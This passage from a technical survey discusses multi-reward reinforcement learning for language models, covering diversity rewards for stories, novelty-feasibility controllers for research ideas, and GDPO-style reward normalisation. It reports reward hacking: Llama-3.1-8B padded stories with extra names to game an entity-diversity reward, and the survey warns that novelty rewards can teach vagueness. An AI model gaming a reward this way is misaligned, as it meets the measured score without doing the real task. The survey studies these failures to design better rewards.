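DPO usually pairs the best answer with the worst. In this example it pairs A with E, which rewards a common answer and penalises a rare one. With $\rho=20\%$, the top band starts at 0.76 and the bottom band ends at 0.34. DivPO then pairs B with D, which favours both quality and rarity. A rare answer can win only if its score is in the top band, so nonsense never wins as long as the reward model scores it low. However, DivPO ignores differences in quality within each band, and a larger $\rho$ lets weaker answers win.

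Lanchantin and colleagues tried three ways to measure rarity: low probability under the model, words that are infrequent in the pool, and a judge model's choice. The first measures rarity relative to the model's own probabilities, and the other two measure it relative to the rest of the pool.

In one experiment, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was prompted to generate a person with a first name, a birthplace and a job. Before training, it used the name "Astrid" more than 10% of the time. DivPO produced up to 30% more diversity in these attributes than the untrained model and up to 46% more than DPO, when both methods generated new pairs during training. The task set a low bar for quality, since the training reward checked only whether the output had the right format. For stories, Lanchantin and colleagues report a 75% increase in diversity at similar win rates.

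In Li and colleagues' comparison, DivPO kept much more variety than quality-only GRPO but had a lower AlpacaEval score (43.5% against 48.7%). Darling scored higher than DivPO on both variety and AlpacaEval. Lanchantin is an author of both the DivPO paper and this comparison, so a poor implementation of DivPO is unlikely to explain its lower scores.

### A reward for different names

Stories can differ in several ways at once, and a single diversity score may miss most of them. In *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation*, Solati Dehkordi and Lampos (2026) reward variety in genre, tone, style and named entities, such as characters and places. A judge model labels ten stories written for the same prompt, and the genre, tone and style rewards are highest when the stories are spread evenly over the available categories.

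Each story gets a quality score from three yes-or-no checks: whether it follows the prompt, whether it reaches an ending and whether it is free of remarks such as "Here is your story". To protect quality, the diversity reward applies only to stories that pass at least two checks. Malformed text gets −1.

The entity reward was harder to get right. If $Q$ is the set of names in a story and $g(v)$ is the number of the $G$ stories that contain name $v$, the original version was

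$$R_{\text{names}}=\left(1-\frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{v\in Q}\frac{g(v)-1}{G-1}\right)^{h}$$

The formula averages the overlap over all the names in a story, so a model can reduce the penalty for a repeated name by adding new ones. Suppose a story has four names, and one appears in all ten stories. With $h=5$, the value in the final experiments, its reward is $0.75^5\approx0.24$. Adding 12 names that appear nowhere else raises the reward to $0.9375^5\approx0.72$, even though the repeated name remains.

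Llama-3.1-8B learned to do this, and its stories then had more than twice as many distinct names as the original model's. The table compares the alternatives, with averages for each group of ten stories.

| Entity reward | Distinct names | Repeated names |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 28 | 4.7 |
| Average overlap | 62 | 2.8 |
| Average overlap, with a penalty for an unusual number of names | 49 | 2.4 |
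| Exponential of the total overlap, made negative | 21 | 2.1 |
| Average overlap with a cap on the number of names that count | **26** | **1.5** |

The penalty reduced the padding but didn't stop it. The exponential version removes the averaging, so an extra name can never raise the reward and may lower it. This probably explains why the stories ended up with fewer names than before. The capped version limits $|Q|$ in the formula to the number of names the original model typically used. If that number is four, the 12 extra names in the example don't increase the reward. Solati Dehkordi and Lampos chose this version because it reduced repetition and kept the number of names close to normal.

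NoveltyBench treats stories that differ only in their names as the same, so the other three rewards matter more for a reader who wants new plots. But those rewards don't measure plot either, since ten stories could have different genres and tones and still follow the same sequence of events.

The full method increased the average number of genres in a set of ten stories from about 1.9 to 3.4, out of a possible nine. Average quality rose from 0.92 to 0.99 on a scale from 0 to 1, mostly because more stories reached an ending. Human raters gave the method's sets of stories 3.87 out of 5 for diversity, compared with 2.95 and 2.82 for two earlier methods, but they did not rate the original model.

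Measuring variety by a single distance can be misleading. One of those earlier methods, a diversity-weighted form of DPO, produced the stories that were furthest apart by cosine distance, which compares vectors that represent meaning, but only 1.7% of its stories were complete. Training the new method on cosine distance instead of the four rewards also raised the distance slightly, from 0.226 to 0.230, but the stories varied much less in genre, tone and style.

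### Changing the training data instead

Much of the improvement in the short-story study came before reinforcement learning, when Solati Dehkordi and Lampos trained the model on 18 million tokens of fiction and then restored part of its ability to follow instructions. Average coverage of genres, tones and styles was 0.45 for the original model, 0.48 after GRPO alone, 0.56 after the fiction training alone, and 0.67 after both. GRPO can only reinforce answers that the policy already samples, so a diversity reward has little effect if all ten stories are alike.

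*CreativeInstruct* (Sahu, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin, 2026) changes only the training examples and uses no diversity reward. It relies on the base model, the version of a language model before instruction training, which usually writes with more variety but less control. A program creates each example by switching between the base model and the instruction-trained model. The base model supplies most of the words where many continuations are plausible, and the instruction-trained model supplies the punctuation and the more predictable words. Markers surround the passages from the base model.

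Sahu and colleagues then fine-tuned the instruction-trained model on 12,000 of these examples. The resulting model inserts the markers itself and needs no second model during generation. To measure plot variety, they used a judge model to reduce each story to a graph of characters and events and estimate how much of one graph would have to change to match another.

| Model | Plot diversity, before → after | Coherence (1–5) | Relevance (1–5) | Writing quality (1–10) |
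|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | 0.366 → 0.545 | 3.69 → 3.55 | 3.99 → 3.39 | 5.93 → 6.65 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.442 → 0.523 | 4.18 → 3.82 | 4.26 → 3.84 | 6.17 → 6.42 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.416 → 0.483 | 4.54 → 3.89 | 4.91 → 4.31 | 5.84 → 6.34 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.453 → 0.498 | 3.50 → 3.47 | 3.36 → 3.02 | 6.56 → 6.90 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.466 → 0.478 | 4.45 → 4.36 | 4.76 → 4.01 | 7.39 → 6.32 |

Plot diversity rose in all five models, though only slightly in the last. The paper's claim that this comes without a loss of quality holds for only some measures. A reward model trained on human preferences about writing scored four of the five higher, but coherence and relevance fell in every case. Human annotators found the new stories more creative than the instruction-trained models' in 70.3% of comparisons, but this doesn't show whether the new stories followed the prompt equally well.

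The markers themselves seem to help. Training on the same text without them gave lower coherence for all five models and lower relevance for three, but slightly higher relevance for Llama-3.1 8B and Qwen3 32B.

Better data and a diversity reward could also be combined. Sahu and colleagues used ordinary GRPO, with no diversity term in the reward, to train two versions of Qwen3 8B on mathematics: the standard model and one already trained on the new writing data. The version trained on the writing data scored about 4% higher on the AMC competition problems and about 5 points higher on MATH. Nobody has yet reported adding Darling's diversity reward to such a starting point, although the short-story results suggest that it would have more variety to reinforce.

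## Trading novelty against feasibility in research ideas

The methods in the previous section mostly pair novelty or variety with a general measure of quality, but LDC, the idea-writing system from the first section, pairs novelty with feasibility. Li and colleagues first posted it in December 2024 and later revised it. Each idea it writes includes a method and an experiment plan. LDC has a separate reward and control for novelty, feasibility and effectiveness.

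Training starts with examples drawn from 1,000 conference papers. For each paper, Llama 3 70B extracted the central idea and picked the earlier paper that had contributed most to it. The model being trained then learned to write the idea when given the earlier paper. This stage teaches the format of an idea, and reinforcement learning is supposed to improve the quality.

### Labels from finished projects

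Llama 3 labelled the training data for the reward models. It scored feasibility mainly from the method and experimental setup, including dataset size and model complexity, and effectiveness mainly from the results. The feasibility scale assumes one or two months of work with limited computing hardware. A score of 5 means the project is possible with careful planning and some changes, and a 6 means reasonable planning is enough.

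Each reward model is a language model with a small added network that produces the score. During reinforcement learning it scores newly generated ideas, so the effectiveness model has to predict how well experiments would turn out before anyone has run them. Its training labels reflect the results of actual experiments. But every paper in the training data describes a project that its researchers finished, so the feasibility model was probably trained on very few infeasible ideas.

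### Controllers that shift the model's activations

A language model passes each token through a stack of layers, and each layer outputs a list of numbers called activations. LDC adds one learned adjustment per facet to these activations:

$$M'=M+\epsilon_n W_n M+\epsilon_f W_f M+\epsilon_e W_e M$$

Here $M$ is the original list, the matrices $W_n$, $W_f$ and $W_e$ are the controllers for novelty, feasibility and effectiveness, and each $\epsilon$ sets the strength of one controller. If all three strengths are zero, the activations don't change. Suppose $M$ is (1.0, 0.5) and the novelty controller's adjustment is (0.2, −0.1). A strength of 1 gives (1.2, 0.4), and a strength of 4 gives (1.8, 0.1).

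Li and colleagues trained each controller with PPO against its own reward, with its strength set to 1. They argue that training on a weighted sum would make the rewards interfere with each other. In their example, the best directions for changing the model's parameters are [1, 0] for feasibility, [0, 1] for effectiveness and [−1, 0] for novelty. The average is [0, 1/3], which improves only effectiveness. Separate training avoids this conflict, but it can return when a user turns on all three controllers, because opposite adjustments to the activations also cancel.

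The simplest setting keeps all three strengths at 1 for the whole idea. LDC can also reset them for each sentence, using a small recurrent neural network, which reads a sequence step by step and carries a summary forward. To train it, Li and colleagues took 1,000 generated ideas with overall scores above 8 and ran each sentence through the three reward models. They converted each reward $r$ into a target strength between 0 and 5:

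$$\epsilon=5\cdot\frac{r-r_{\min}}{r_{\max}-r_{\min}}$$

If rewards range from 0.2 to 0.9, a sentence that scores 0.76 for novelty and 0.41 for feasibility gets strengths of 4.0 and 1.5. The network learned to predict these strengths from the preceding sentences. It therefore reproduces the pattern in high-scoring ideas, which emphasise novelty more in the method and feasibility more in the experiment plan. The targets are probably noisy, because the reward models were trained on whole ideas and a single sentence contains much less information.

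### What extra novelty costs

Li and colleagues tested the trade-off by raising the strength of the novelty controller. The scores below are out of 10. The last two columns give their weighted sum under two sets of weights.

| Novelty setting | Novelty | Feasibility | Total, equal weights | Total, novelty 0.7 and feasibility 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.4 | 6.1 | **6.25** | 6.31 |
| 2 | 6.4 | 5.8 | 6.10 | 6.22 |
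| 3 | 7.0 | 5.3 | 6.15 | 6.49 |
| 4 | 7.3 | 4.9 | 6.10 | **6.58** |

From setting 1 to setting 4, novelty rose by 0.9 and feasibility fell by 1.2, or about 1.3 points of feasibility lost for each point of novelty gained. Setting 2 is worse than setting 1 because it loses feasibility without adding novelty. Settings 1, 3 and 4 lie on a straight line, so a weighted sum of the two scores is highest at setting 1 if the weight on novelty is below about 0.57 and at setting 4 if it is above. Setting 3 is never the single best choice, since it only ties with the other two at that threshold.

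Li and Chen (2026) say in *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* that the expectation of a trade-off came from earlier research, and that this test was a later check on the finished system. Li is the first author of both papers. The controllers were trained only at a strength of 1, so some of the loss of feasibility at higher strengths may come from pushing the activations beyond the range seen in training. An untrained direction of the same size would be a useful comparison. If it also lowered feasibility, the loss would not be specific to novelty.

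### Raising both scores at once

Despite the trade-off, research ideas can become more novel without becoming less feasible. The table compares versions of LDC based on Llama 3 8B, all after reinforcement learning.

| Controllers in use | Novelty | Feasibility | Effectiveness | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.4 | 5.7 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| Novelty only | **6.3** | 5.3 | 5.4 | 5.8 |
| Feasibility only | 5.1 | **6.8** | 5.3 | 5.3 |
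| Effectiveness only | 5.4 | 5.8 | **6.3** | 5.7 |
| All three, fixed strengths | 5.9 | 6.3 | 6.0 | 6.1 |
| All three, reset for each sentence | 6.2 | 6.4 | 6.1 | **6.3** |

Using all three controllers improved every score, so the uncontrolled model was not on the Pareto front. Resetting the controllers' strengths for each sentence raised novelty by 0.8 and feasibility by 0.7 over the uncontrolled model. Both scores also rose with Llama 2 7B (by 0.4 and 0.1) and Qwen2.5 3B (by 0.6 and 0.2). A trade-off remains among the controlled versions, because the novelty controller alone gives the highest novelty and the feasibility controller alone the highest feasibility. Before accepting a loss in novelty or feasibility, a developer should check whether the model can still improve on both.

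The two tables don't quite agree. Feasibility is 5.3 here with the novelty controller alone, but 6.1 in the first row of the trade-off table at what looks like the same setting, perhaps because the other controllers stayed on in the trade-off test. The difference of 0.8 is two-thirds of the total drop in feasibility from setting 1 to setting 4, so the exchange rate of 1.3 is only a rough guide.

### How reliable the ratings are

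GPT-4 produced the automatic scores, with related papers retrieved to help it judge novelty. Li and colleagues report that its scores correlate with experts' scores at 0.982 for novelty and 0.948 for feasibility. Calculating the correlations from the average scores of the seven systems in the expert study gives the same values. The high correlations therefore show only that GPT-4 ranked the seven systems much as the experts did, which is far easier than judging individual ideas.

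In the expert study, 15 researchers rated ideas generated from 30 papers, with three researchers per idea and about three minutes per rating. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa (0 is chance and 1 is perfect), was 0.70 for feasibility, 0.65 for effectiveness and only 0.41 for novelty. Their average novelty rating rose from 5.2 for Llama 3 without controllers to 5.7 for the version that resets its controllers for each sentence, and their average feasibility rating rose from 5.7 to 6.4. This supports the claim that both can rise together. However, the experts' effectiveness ratings did not improve (5.5 without controllers and 5.4 with them), whereas GPT-4's rose by 0.5. The experts also remarked that steering more strongly toward novelty gave more creative but sometimes less practical ideas, which fits the trade-off.

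A more relevant test compared the reward models' scores with the experts' average scores on 90 individual ideas. The correlations were 0.74 for novelty, 0.83 for feasibility and 0.77 for effectiveness. The ideas came from three versions of the system that differed in quality, so part of each correlation probably reflects differences between the versions. Training with GRPO or PPO would require scores that distinguish better from worse ideas within one version.

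Li and Chen's own 2026 experiment gives another reason for caution. They took early versions of 26 published ideas and compared two revisions of each, the one the researchers went on to carry out and an untested rewrite by a language model. A judge that saw only the text preferred the researchers' version on novelty, by 19 pairs to 3. On feasibility it preferred the rewrite, by 16 to 8, even though the researchers had shown their version was feasible by carrying it out. With so few pairs, the feasibility result could be due to chance, or it could be due to the rewrites being longer.

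When the judge could search the literature, the researchers' lead on novelty narrowed to 13 pairs against 9. The researchers' claims were specific enough to match recent papers, while some of the rewrites' claims were too general to match anything. A novelty reward that relies on search could therefore teach a model to be vague. Li and Chen recommend that a judge treat a claim as unsupported if the search finds nothing to compare it with.

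### Ratings before and after the experiments

The most direct evidence about ratings of proposals comes from *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025). The study recruited 43 researchers to carry out randomly assigned ideas, 24 from a system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 19 from human experts. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours on each project and wrote a short paper. Other experts then reviewed the papers and code without knowing where the ideas came from. The table compares their scores with those the original proposals had received, all out of 10.

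| Score | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The novelty score of the AI ideas fell by 1.05 points, while that of the human ideas barely changed. All four scores fell significantly more for the AI ideas than for the human ideas and ended up lower, but the final differences were not statistically significant when each project counted once.

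GRPO only compares ideas with each other, so a fall in the average novelty score wouldn't matter much, but failing to predict which ideas are more novel would. The study found almost no correlation between the novelty scores before and after (−0.02 for AI ideas and −0.08 for human ideas). With only 24 AI ideas, their result is compatible with a true correlation from about −0.4 to 0.4, and disagreement among reviewers also pulls the correlation toward zero. The study therefore can't rule out that the proposal scores contain some useful information, but it gives no evidence that they do.

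Changes to the ideas during the work explain little of the drop. The researchers made about three changes per project, all to experimental details. In six AI projects, they replaced a planned human evaluation with an automatic one to save time and money, but leaving those projects out didn't change the conclusions. The drop more likely occurred because reviewers of the proposals often assumed that the method would work, while reviewers of the finished papers saw the results, along with missing baselines and high computing costs. Disappointing results may also have lowered their opinion of an idea's novelty, so the later novelty scores may not reflect novelty alone.

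The study covered only ideas for prompting techniques that a researcher could test within three months, and reviewers did not score feasibility again after the ideas had been carried out. It is therefore better evidence about rewarding novelty than about LDC's exchange rate between novelty and feasibility. A reward based on the proposals alone would have favoured the AI ideas by almost 0.9 points of novelty, an advantage that disappeared once people had carried them out. Training on such a reward could easily make the problem worse, because the policy would learn whatever makes a proposal sound new.

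### Later rewards for research ideas

In *Reinforcing Agentic Creativity in Scientific Ideation with Night Science*, Kargupta, Cucerzan and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters to write long research proposals. Before writing, the model can search for papers, simulate a debate or challenge an assumption, and it sets how adventurous each step should be. GPT-4.1 judges novelty, feasibility and relevance, and the reward weights the three equally. Novelty and relevance are averaged over the separate ideas in a proposal, but feasibility is the lowest score among its experimental plans, so a proposal whose three plans score 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 gets 0.3 for feasibility instead of the average, 0.7.

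This stops an easy phase from hiding an impossible one. But the outer rule is still a sum, so extra novelty can make up for low feasibility. In their headline figures, which don't include feasibility, Kargupta and colleagues report a 27.8% wider range of research directions than the base model and gains of up to 66.2 percentage points in originality.

*TIGER* (2026) mainly rewards ideas for fitting a particular researcher's taste, and uses novelty and feasibility as penalties. The novelty penalty applies if an idea largely repeats existing work, and the feasibility penalty applies if the study would be hard to carry out or evaluate. Once an idea avoids the novelty penalty, making it sound more radical therefore adds little to the reward. A program also rewrites each idea in neutral language before scoring its fit, so that persuasive wording doesn't raise the reward. The same step would be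 a sensible precaution for a novelty reward.

Salimi, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2026), in *Debate as Reward*, avoid scoring novelty during training because, they reason, language models recognise similarity more reliably. They give a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model the research question behind a published paper. The reward is 1 if the model's idea matches the paper's core method and 0 otherwise. Three judge agents discuss each case. On 177 examples labelled by experts, every idea that the final version of the judge accepted was a true match. That result is probably optimistic, because Salimi and colleagues used the same examples to choose between versions of the judge.

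Rewarding a model for matching a published paper has the advantage that somebody has already carried out the idea. But a different idea that would have worked just as well earns no reward, which is also a weakness of the fixed lists of viewpoints discussed in the section on coverage. A developer also can't use this reward to ask for more novelty or more feasibility.

### Rewarding the results of experiments

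A reward based on experiments avoids guessing an idea's quality from its proposal, but it can push the model toward easy ideas. Si, Yang and colleagues (2026) built a system that turns ideas into code and runs the code, described in *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*. One task was to improve a method for training a small model on mathematics. They used GRPO to train Qwen3-30B-A3B to propose ideas. The reward was the small model's accuracy, or zero if the idea failed to run.

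Average accuracy rose from 25.3% to 34.3% over 40 rounds, still below the unmodified method's 48.0%. The best result in each round showed no clear improvement. On a second task, speeding up the training of a small language model, 51 of the 128 ideas in the first round used one of two simple techniques, and 119 did by the end. Ideas that followed longer reasoning were more likely to fail to run, so the model probably learned to produce simple ideas because they were safer. In effect, the reward favoured feasibility and reduced originality.

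The experimental results did contain useful information, since stronger models given earlier ideas and results in their prompts, but no training, found a method that reached 69.4% on the mathematics task. Penalising similar ideas in the GRPO reward brought no clear gain in the first rounds, so the researchers stopped those runs early. They suggest that future work try novelty as a reward.

Running every idea also takes a lot of computing power, up to 1,024 graphics processors per round on the second task. *The Ideation–Execution Gap* proposes a less compute-intensive option, a reward model that learns from past experiments to predict whether an idea will work. LDC's effectiveness model is an early version of this, since its labels came mainly from published results. Developers who use such a predictor should still run a sample of the trained model's ideas from time to time, because training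 will favour ideas the predictor overrates.

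## Keeping every reward influential during reinforcement learning

An easy reward can crowd out a harder one even when a developer gives both the same weight, because the weight is only one of several things that determine a reward's influence on training. When GRPO works on a weighted sum, the advantage of answer $i$ is

$$A_i=\frac{\sum_k w_k\,(r_{k,i}-\bar r_k)}{\mathrm{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}$$

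where $r_{k,i}$ is the answer's score on reward $k$, $\bar r_k$ is the group's average score on that reward, and $R_1,\dots,R_G$ are the weighted totals of the $G$ answers. A reward's influence is therefore roughly proportional to its weight times the spread of its scores within the group.

Suppose four ideas score 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 for novelty and 0.66, 0.64, 0.62 and 0.60 for feasibility. With equal weights, novelty has ten times the influence of feasibility, and the update favours the most novel idea, which is also the least feasible.

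Difficulty also affects the spread. A yes-or-no reward that the policy earns with probability $p$ has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which is 0.50 when half the answers pass and 0.22 when 5% do. A reward's influence therefore changes as its pass rate changes during training, even if its weight is fixed. Developers can track this by logging each reward's weight times its average standard deviation within groups.

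### Normalising each reward before adding

Researchers at NVIDIA proposed a remedy in January 2026, Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization (GDPO). Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, compute a separate advantage for each reward and apply the weights afterwards:

$$A_{k,i}=\frac{r_{k,i}-\bar r_k}{\mathrm{std}(r_{k,1},\dots,r_{k,G})},\qquad A_i=\sum_k w_k A_{k,i}$$

A final step rescales the advantages across the whole training batch, so that adding rewards does not enlarge the updates. Some runs failed to converge without this step.

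The table compares GRPO and GDPO for two equally weighted yes-or-no rewards, with groups of two answers. The GDPO values are from before the final rescaling.

| First answer | Second answer | Totals | GRPO advantages | GDPO advantages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (1, 0) | 0 and 1 | −1 and +1 | −1 and +1 |
| (0, 0) | (1, 1) | 0 and 2 | −1 and +1 | **−2 and +2** |
| (1, 0) | (1, 1) | 1 and 2 | −1 and +1 | −1 and +1 |
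| (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 1 and 1 | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |

GRPO gives the second answer the same advantage whether it earns one reward more than the first or two, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the size of the gap. GDPO makes the advantage twice as large when the second answer earns both rewards and the first earns neither. (Liu and colleagues' own figures are 0.71 and 1.41, because they use the other convention for the standard deviation.)

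The paper also claims that GDPO separates three answers whose rewards are (1, 1, 0) on one objective and (0, 0, 1) on the other. This is wrong if the weights are equal. The first objective gives advantages of 0.71, 0.71 and −1.41, and the second gives −0.71, −0.71 and 1.41, so each answer's two advantages sum to zero. This happens whenever two yes-or-no rewards add up to 1 for every answer.

GDPO can give different advantages to answers with the same total reward when another answer in the group has a different total. If two answers in a group of four earn only the first reward, a third earns only the second and the fourth earns neither, GRPO gives the first three the same advantage, 0.58. GDPO gives 0.42 to the first two and 0.73 to the third, which earned the rarer reward.

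Unequal weights show the benefit more clearly. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, an answer that earns only the first reward scores 0.6, and one that earns only the second scores 0.4. If these two answers form a group, GRPO turns this small difference into advantages of +1 and −1, the same as if one answer had earned both rewards and the other neither. GDPO gives +0.2 and −0.2, which reflects the chosen weights much better.

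### Tests on tool use, mathematics and code

For tool use, Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Instruct models on 4,000 examples. A correctness reward between −3 and 3 compared the model's tool calls with the right ones, and a format reward of 0 or 1 checked the layout. The table gives averages over five runs on the Berkeley Function Call Leaderboard, a tool-use benchmark.

| Training | Accuracy, 1.5B | Correct format, 1.5B | Accuracy, 3B | Correct format, 3B |
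|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.9% | 4.7% | 31.9% | 58.4% |
| GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% | 39.2% | 81.6% |
| GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation | 29.3% | 0% | – | – |
| GDPO | **32.8%** | **80.7%** | **40.9%** | **82.2%** |

Removing the division from GRPO would also separate the totals (0, 1) and (0, 2), but the model trained this way never learned the format. This is possibly because standard GRPO enlarges a format difference to full size whenever the answers tie on correctness, whereas without the division that difference stays small compared with the six-point range of the correctness reward.

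In mathematics, one reward was for a correct answer and the other for staying within 4,000 tokens. Training used about 40,000 competition problems. The table shows results on AIME, a hard competition with 30 problems.

| Model | Accuracy, before | Accuracy, GRPO | Accuracy, GDPO | Over-length, before | Over-length, GRPO | Over-length, GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 29.8% | 23.1% | 29.4% | 91.5% | 10.8% | 6.5% |
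| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 55.4% | 50.2% | 53.1% | 85.6% | 2.1% | 0.2% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 63.7% | 54.6% | 56.9% | 71.3% | 2.5% | 0.1% |

GDPO beat GRPO on both measures. GDPO training made answers much shorter, but it also made all three models less accurate on AIME. Across the three models and five benchmarks, GDPO produced fewer over-length answers than GRPO in all 15 comparisons. Its accuracy was higher in ten, equal in one and lower in four, so the paper's claim that GDPO consistently outperforms GRPO overstates the accuracy results.

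With the 1.5-billion-parameter model, both methods earned nearly all of the length reward within about 100 steps, while correctness fell. It then recovered under both methods, but began to fall again under GRPO after about 400 steps.

The coding test used DeepSeek-R1-7B. With rewards for passing tests and for brevity, GDPO had a higher pass rate than GRPO on all four benchmarks, by 1.1 to 3.3 points. Adding a third reward for code that runs without errors reduced bugs under both methods, and more under GDPO. But keeping a third reward influential can worsen results on the first two. GDPO's pass rate was slightly lower with three rewards than with two on three benchmarks, and 3.3 points lower on the fourth.

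### Why a smaller weight on length changed little

Liu and colleagues then tried to make correctness count for more than brevity. They kept the correctness weight at 1, lowered the length weight in steps to 0.25, and trained DeepSeek-R1-7B at each setting. They also tried a conditioned reward, which pays for an easier goal only if the answer has reached a threshold on a harder one:

$$\tilde r_{\text{length}}=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if the answer is correct and within 4,000 tokens}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

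With equal weights, the plain sum gives a short wrong answer the same total as a long correct one. Under the conditioned reward, the short wrong answer gets no reward. The table shows GDPO's results on AIME.

| Length weight | Accuracy, plain reward | Over-length, plain reward | Accuracy, conditioned reward | Over-length, conditioned reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53.1% | 0.2% | **57.7%** | 12.3% |
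| 0.75 | 54.4% | 1.5% | 56.0% | 31.9% |
| 0.5 | 53.8% | 0.8% | **57.7%** | 32.1% |
| 0.25 | 54.7% | 3.9% | **57.7%** | 32.8% |

Cutting the weight on the plain reward to 0.75 or 0.5 hardly changed the results. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the difference in difficulty between the rewards, since a model tends to maximise the easier one first, whatever its weight.

GRPO's normalisation is a further reason, because it can cancel the weight on the length reward. Suppose all the answers to a hard problem are wrong and only some are short. Only the length reward then varies within the group, so the standard deviation of the total rewards is proportional to the length weight. GRPO divides by this standard deviation, which cancels the weight, so a weight of 0.25 produces the same advantages as a weight of 1. GDPO keeps the weight in such a group, but the length reward still favours short wrong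 answers, and the correctness reward can't offset this because it is the same for every answer.

Conditioning the reward had a much larger effect. At a weight of 1, it raised AIME accuracy from 53.1% to 57.7%, above its level before training, but also raised the share of over-length answers from 0.2% to 12.3%. The AIME gain is equivalent to between one and two problems. Average accuracy over the five benchmarks rose less, from 68.8% to 70.4%. With GRPO, conditioning raised AIME accuracy from 50.2% to 53.3% and over-length answers from 2.1% to 29.2%.

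Some of the gain may come from allowing longer answers. Extra length can't explain all of it, since lowering the weight on the conditioned reward nearly tripled over-length answers without improving AIME accuracy. But the experiment included no plain weights below 0.25, so it doesn't show whether a much smaller weight would have worked about as well as conditioning.

A developer could similarly reward novelty only in ideas that score at least 0.5 for feasibility. This is milder than the gates on rubric criteria discussed earlier, which cancel the whole reward. The developer has to decide which goal comes first. The policy must also already produce some ideas that meet the threshold, or the novelty reward never applies.

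None of these tests measures emphasis in prose, and a program could check every reward in them. A judge's scores for novelty or feasibility contain errors, which GDPO's division by the standard deviation can enlarge when the scores are close together. Darling, the method for rewarding varied answers, leaves out the division for this reason. We therefore can't tell from GDPO's results whether normalising each facet separately would help with research ideas.

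Song, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?*, raise another problem with the division. They train a model to talk with simulated dementia patients, and many of the dialogues in a group receive the same reward. If seven dialogues get 0 and one gets 1, normalisation gives the seven an advantage of −0.38, even though nothing marks them as worse than ordinary. Song and colleagues replace each score with its rank, rescaled to run from −1 to 1, with tied scores sharing a middle rank. This reduces the penalty for the seven to −0.14 but doesn't remove it. Ranking also ignores the size of the gaps between scores, so it doesn't protect against noise among nearly equal scores.

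### Shifting weight to rewards with room to improve

GDPO can keep a nearly perfect reward influential for too long. If three of four answers are short enough, the long one gets a length advantage of −1.73, even if 99% of answers in the rest of the batch are short. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered*, propose SA-MRPO, which reduces the weight of each reward as its average approaches its maximum:

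$$s_k=\frac{\bar r_k^{\text{batch}}-r_k^{\min}}{r_k^{\max}-r_k^{\min}},\qquad \tilde w_k=w_k(1-s_k)^{\gamma}$$

Here $\bar r_k^{\text{batch}}$ is the average over the whole batch, $r_k^{\min}$ and $r_k^{\max}$ are the lowest and highest possible scores, and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the adjustment. With $\gamma=0$, the method is GDPO. If the average is 0.45 for correctness and 0.95 for length, $\gamma=0.75$ changes equal weights to 0.64 and 0.11, a ratio of about 6 to 1.

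Suppose that, of the three answers that cancelled under GDPO, the first two are correct but long and the third is wrong but short. With these adjusted weights, the correct answers each get +0.38 and the wrong one gets −0.75, before the batch rescaling.

Wang and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B with rewards for correctness and brevity. The table shows the average of each reward on an evaluation set, with results for the trained versions averaged over three runs. SAW, a competing method, weights each reward according to how much its scores vary relative to their average.

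| Method | Correctness | Length reward |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.327 | 0.419 |
| GDPO | 0.448 | **0.997** |
| SAW | 0.510 | 0.927 |
| SA-MRPO, $\gamma=0.25$ | 0.476 | 0.986 |
| SA-MRPO, $\gamma=0.5$ | 0.485 | 0.966 |
| SA-MRPO, $\gamma=0.75$ | 0.533 | 0.923 |
| SA-MRPO, $\gamma=1$ | **0.540** | 0.899 |

Raising $\gamma$ improved correctness and lowered the length reward, as intended. On four mathematics benchmarks, SA-MRPO with $\gamma=0.75$ averaged 49.9%, compared with 42.6% for GDPO, 47.4% for SAW and 47.8% for the original model. Its answers averaged 856 tokens, about the same as SAW's, while the original model's averaged 2,212. The lead over SAW is about as large as the variation between training runs.

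The average also does not show a large loss on the hardest problems, those from AIME, where accuracy fell from 50.0% before training to 28.3% after. The overall gain over the original model may be partly due to the test's limit of 4,096 tokens. Liu and colleagues tested what appears to be the same original model with a limit of 32,000 tokens, and it solved 93.6% of the MATH problems, compared with 60.0% of the MATH500 subset here.

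In separate tests with Qwen2.5 models of 3 and 7 billion parameters, with one training run per setting, SA-MRPO was more accurate than GDPO in 12 of 15 comparisons. It also produced more over-length answers in 10 of the 15, though these never exceeded 1.7% of its answers. On code, its pass rate was 0.6 to 2.3 points higher than GDPO's on three of four benchmarks, but its bug rate was equal or higher on all four.

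SA-MRPO assumes that the model can keep improving on each reward until it reaches the maximum score. A judge that never rates feasibility above 0.6 would violate this assumption, and the method would treat feasibility as needing improvement indefinitely. The method also changes the balance that the developer chose. A developer who wants novelty and feasibility to count equally throughout training would instead get a ratio that depends on their average scores.

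Wang and colleagues tested one kind of faulty reward by setting the length reward of randomly chosen answers to zero. With 10% of answers affected, the results barely changed. With 30% affected, correctness fell by 5.9 points under GDPO and by 2.1 or 2.7 points under SA-MRPO, depending on $\gamma$. These are single runs, and a judge's errors are rarely random, but the result suggests that changing the weights during training does not always worsen the effects of noise.

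### Setting the penalty within each group of answers

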